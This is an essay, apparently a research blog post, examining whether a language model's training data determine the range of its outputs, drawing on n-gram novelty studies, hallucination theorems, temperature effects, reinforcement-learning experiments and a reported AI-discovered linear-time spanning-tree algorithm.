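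A model can also have nearly the lowest possible loss and still regularly write things that its source never would. Suppose a model gives 1 per cent of its probability at every step to tokens that the source would never produce there, and is otherwise perfect. This multiplies the probability of every correct token by 0.99, which adds only 0.01 nats to the loss. But the chance of writing 500 tokens without any of these errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

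The word "dataset" is also somewhat ambiguous. The argument above is about the source of the text, but a training file is only a sample from that source. The model with the lowest loss on the file is one that recites it. How close a model comes to doing so depends on how long it trains and with what settings. Kim and colleagues, for instance, got quite different test losses from the same 200 million tokens by changing the weight decay. Betker did include the condition that a model has "enough weights and training time", but that means accepting that size matters.

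### Three meanings of range

The range of a model's outputs could mean any of these:

- its possible outputs, which are all the strings it gives a probability above zero
- its typical outputs, which are the ones that turn up in ordinary sampling
- its reachable outputs, which are the ones somebody can get with a well-chosen prompt or a large number of attempts

If "range" means the set of possible outputs, the training data do not fix it, for the trivial reason that language models commonly give every string some probability (Kalai and Vempala, 2023, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*). Even an untrained model that treats all 50,257 tokens as equally likely gives any particular string of 100 tokens a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Training changes these probabilities but leaves every string possible.

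Typical outputs are probably what Betker had in mind, and most of the evidence concerns them.

Reachable outputs depend on effort as well as on the model. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a certain output, the chance of getting it at least once in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An output with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in ordinary use, but a million attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing it. This is only useful if somebody can recognise the right output, for example by running a program that checks the answer. A model can also copy a phone number it never saw in training from its prompt, so an output should count as reachable only if the prompt doesn't already contain it.

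### Predicting text from other sources

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured the loss on Wikipedia, a general crawl of the web and two collections of books, which tests whether the models generalise to other sources. On all of these, the loss fell as a power of model size, with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. The gap in loss between WebText2 and the other sources was small and grew very slowly as the models got larger.

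A model's loss on WebText2 almost entirely predicted its loss on the other texts, whether or not it had finished training and whether it was deep or shallow. This is a limited version of the convergence that Betker described, since transformers that had learned the training source equally well also did equally well on other texts. The gap between the losses on WebText2 and elsewhere also fits the claim, because making a model larger did not make up for training it on a different kind of text.

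The experiment doesn't support a much stronger claim, though, because the other sources were presumably mostly ordinary English, much of which resembles what Reddit users link to. A test on text in a language that was rare in WebText2 would have been more informative. Network design also mattered in the same study, where LSTMs did worse than transformers.

### How much generated text is new

Whether models mostly copy is easier to check. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the 334 billion tokens of the Pile to quickly look up runs of any length. They had the Pythia models write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, and counted how many runs of tokens never occur in the Pile. For comparison, they did the same with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was collected.

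| Length of run | New in text by Pythia 12B | New in text by people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Most of the model's output was therefore new, at least word for word. Many of the longer copied passages were software licences and standard code. One 64-token stretch of a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

An earlier study by McCoy and colleagues found the opposite pattern in small models trained on 40 gigabytes of text. As Merrill and colleagues report it, only 2 to 3 per cent of the two-token runs in those models' output were new, compared with 6 per cent in human text, while their long runs were more novel than those in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the scale of the models and data.

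Larger models copied more. For each token in a document, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens ending at that point that also occurs in the Pile. The average was 4.2 tokens for the model with 70 million parameters and 6.2 for the model with 12 billion. The newer human text averaged 4.7, so the largest model repeated longer runs from the Pile than people did.

I think the larger models are more likely to be moving towards their source, the Pile, than away from it. The Pile contains many duplicates. A quarter of the documents held out from it for testing share a run of at least 50 tokens with the training text, and the average matching run across the held-out documents is 30 tokens long. A model that matched the Pile perfectly would reproduce this repetition. By that standard, the largest Pythia model still produces text that is far more novel than the Pile's, and models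 get closer to the Pile as they grow, as Betker's claim predicts.

These figures show that a model can produce strings that aren't in its training data. But a new sequence of ten tokens doesn't necessarily have new content. It may be a familiar sentence with a different name in it or, as Merrill and colleagues point out, it may be nonsense.

### Invented facts

A model's new text is sometimes false. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well must produce false statements about arbitrary facts, and that the training data largely determine how many. An arbitrary fact is one that nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why.

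Suppose the training data contain a million statements about people's lunches, all of them true, and that 400,000 of these appear exactly once. A statement picked at random from the data then has a 40 per cent chance of appearing nowhere else in them. The next statement from the same source is in much the same position, so it has about a 40 per cent chance of being new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to judge how much of a population a sample has missed.

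A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. A calibrated model must therefore give about 40 per cent of its probability to lunches that aren't in its training data. The training data don't show which of those lunches took place, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all of that 40 per cent goes to false statements.

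With 99 per cent confidence, and leaving out some technical conditions, the theorem gives

$$\text{false share} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; 300\,\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of training statements. If there are a million possible false lunches for every true one, the last two terms take off less than one percentage point. A calibrated model would then invent at least 39 per cent of the lunches it describes.

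Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the relation in controlled simulations and reports that the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved the rate of false statements.

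A model could avoid inventing facts by giving up calibration, but only if it recited its training data or declined to answer. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the same mathematical setting to prove that a model which gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Extra training data can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

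The data largely determine how often a calibrated model invents facts. But in this setting a false statement is defined as one the source would never produce, so even a model trained well on perfect data produces statements outside the source's range. This is a problem for the claim that data fix the range of outputs.

The theorem also assumes that unseen true statements look just like unseen false ones. Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic and anything else that follows from rules, because a model can learn the rules. They also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts it has seen many times. Whoever produces a new mathematical result can check its proof, so an output that goes beyond the training data isn't necessarily wrong.

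### Size and decoding settings

Even if the training data fixed everything about an ideal model, a real model's size would still determine how much of the distribution it captures. Huang and colleagues found that a small model can fail to learn rare tasks at all, so two models of different sizes trained on the same text can have different ranges of outputs.

The settings for generating text matter as well, and they can change typical outputs without any change to the data or the parameters. The most common setting is the temperature T, which replaces each probability $p_i$ with

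$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If the options for the next token are "door" at 50 per cent and "window" and "letter" at 25 per cent each, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 67, 17 and 17 per cent. The effect compounds over a passage, so a text that takes one of the less likely options at ten such choices in a row becomes about 58 times less probable. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has only one output.

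The range of a model's outputs can vary greatly with the method used to choose tokens. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the share of new ten-token runs from 93 to 71 per cent. They also tried beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. With eight continuations, the same model always produced the same document, which included 408 consecutive tokens from the Pile.

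### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Companies also train their models further, often to move them away from the distribution of the original data. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, in which further training reduced false statements but made the model less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam.

For mathematics and programming, the main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from its own text as training makes the successful attempts more probable. If this only makes solutions the model could already produce more frequent, the original data might still limit what it can solve.

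Researchers usually examine this by counting the problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set will solve 2 per cent of them in a single attempt, but 99 per cent within 256 attempts. If training then raises its chance to 40 per cent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, it will solve 20 per cent in a single attempt, but never more than half, however many attempts it makes.

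Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that something like this happens in practice, because models without reinforcement learning catch up when they get enough attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. These are the percentages of problems solved:

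| Attempts | Before reinforcement learning | After | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

In the mixture, the original model writes the text, except that wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differ, the trained model's token is used. This happens at only about 4 per cent of tokens, yet in the main experiment it recovered 90 per cent of the improvement on single attempts. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 per cent by itself. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, more than halved the original model's accuracy. Much of what the model gained from training seems to be the ability to use skills it already had at the right time.

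The trained model's attempts also varied less. In 16 attempts at a problem, the original model began in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained one in 3.2. The number of different final answers fell from 9.4 to 8.0. Part of the drop in final answers is harmless, because a model that is right more often will give fewer different answers.

The mixture kept more of the variety, with 9.7 different openings, and solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model. So it seems possible to get most of the accuracy without losing as much variety. The mixture also solved more problems than the original model, but that difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't take their results as proof that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, and they note that no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model can do.

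Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, are more optimistic. They first explain why the usual method stalls on hard problems. In a common version of it, the adjustment for each attempt depends on

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts at that problem, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $r_i$ equals the mean, every adjustment is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts at a time, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts would give it something to learn from in only 1.6 per cent of rounds.

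To remedy this, they found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five models and three sets of test problems, the share solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

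Both sides can cite this result as support. The models began solving problems they could not solve before, but only after they received new data, about 60 worked solutions. That is so little text that the models must already have had most of what they needed. Two of the test sets are single years of AIME with 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises a score by more than three points.

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can add abilities without a teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who found that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that models learn new skills by combining old ones. This seems plausible to me, because a solution that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts can become common and may then serve as a step in a solution that was previously too improbable to find. On this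 view, "sharpening" and "adding abilities" differ mainly in degree, because every solution was possible from the start.

### An algorithm that no dataset contained

In November 2026, a model came up with something that its training data can't have included. The problem was to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. The fastest method that didn't rely on random choices took time proportional to n × α(n) for a network of size n. The factor α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, but for decades nobody could remove it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had published a method that takes time proportional to n.

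The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with very little intellectual help from people. Their own work was verifying the result, then simplifying and clarifying it.

An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, published by OpenAI in October 2026, may be a similar case. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for many years, read the proof and found that it uses a completely new kind of code. Her comments appear in Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), along with the warning that hardly anyone had yet understood the proof.

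The spanning tree algorithm is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that a model can produce only what its training data contained. Nobody had known such an algorithm, so no dataset can have included it. The data may still have mattered. Researchers had already published a fast method that uses random choices and a fast way to check whether a given tree has the lowest total weight. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem that also had help from Astra, cites both. Astra's training text probably included work like this, so the model may have combined known ideas in a new way, much as a human researcher would.

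The case also doesn't show what the initial training on text can achieve by itself. Khanna and colleagues used Astra at its highest effort settings, which let a model do far more computation before answering, and they could check its output. The model was therefore able to produce the algorithm, but the algorithm may have been very far from a typical output. To find out how much the result depended on the earlier papers, somebody would have to train a similar model without them and see whether it still found the algorithm.
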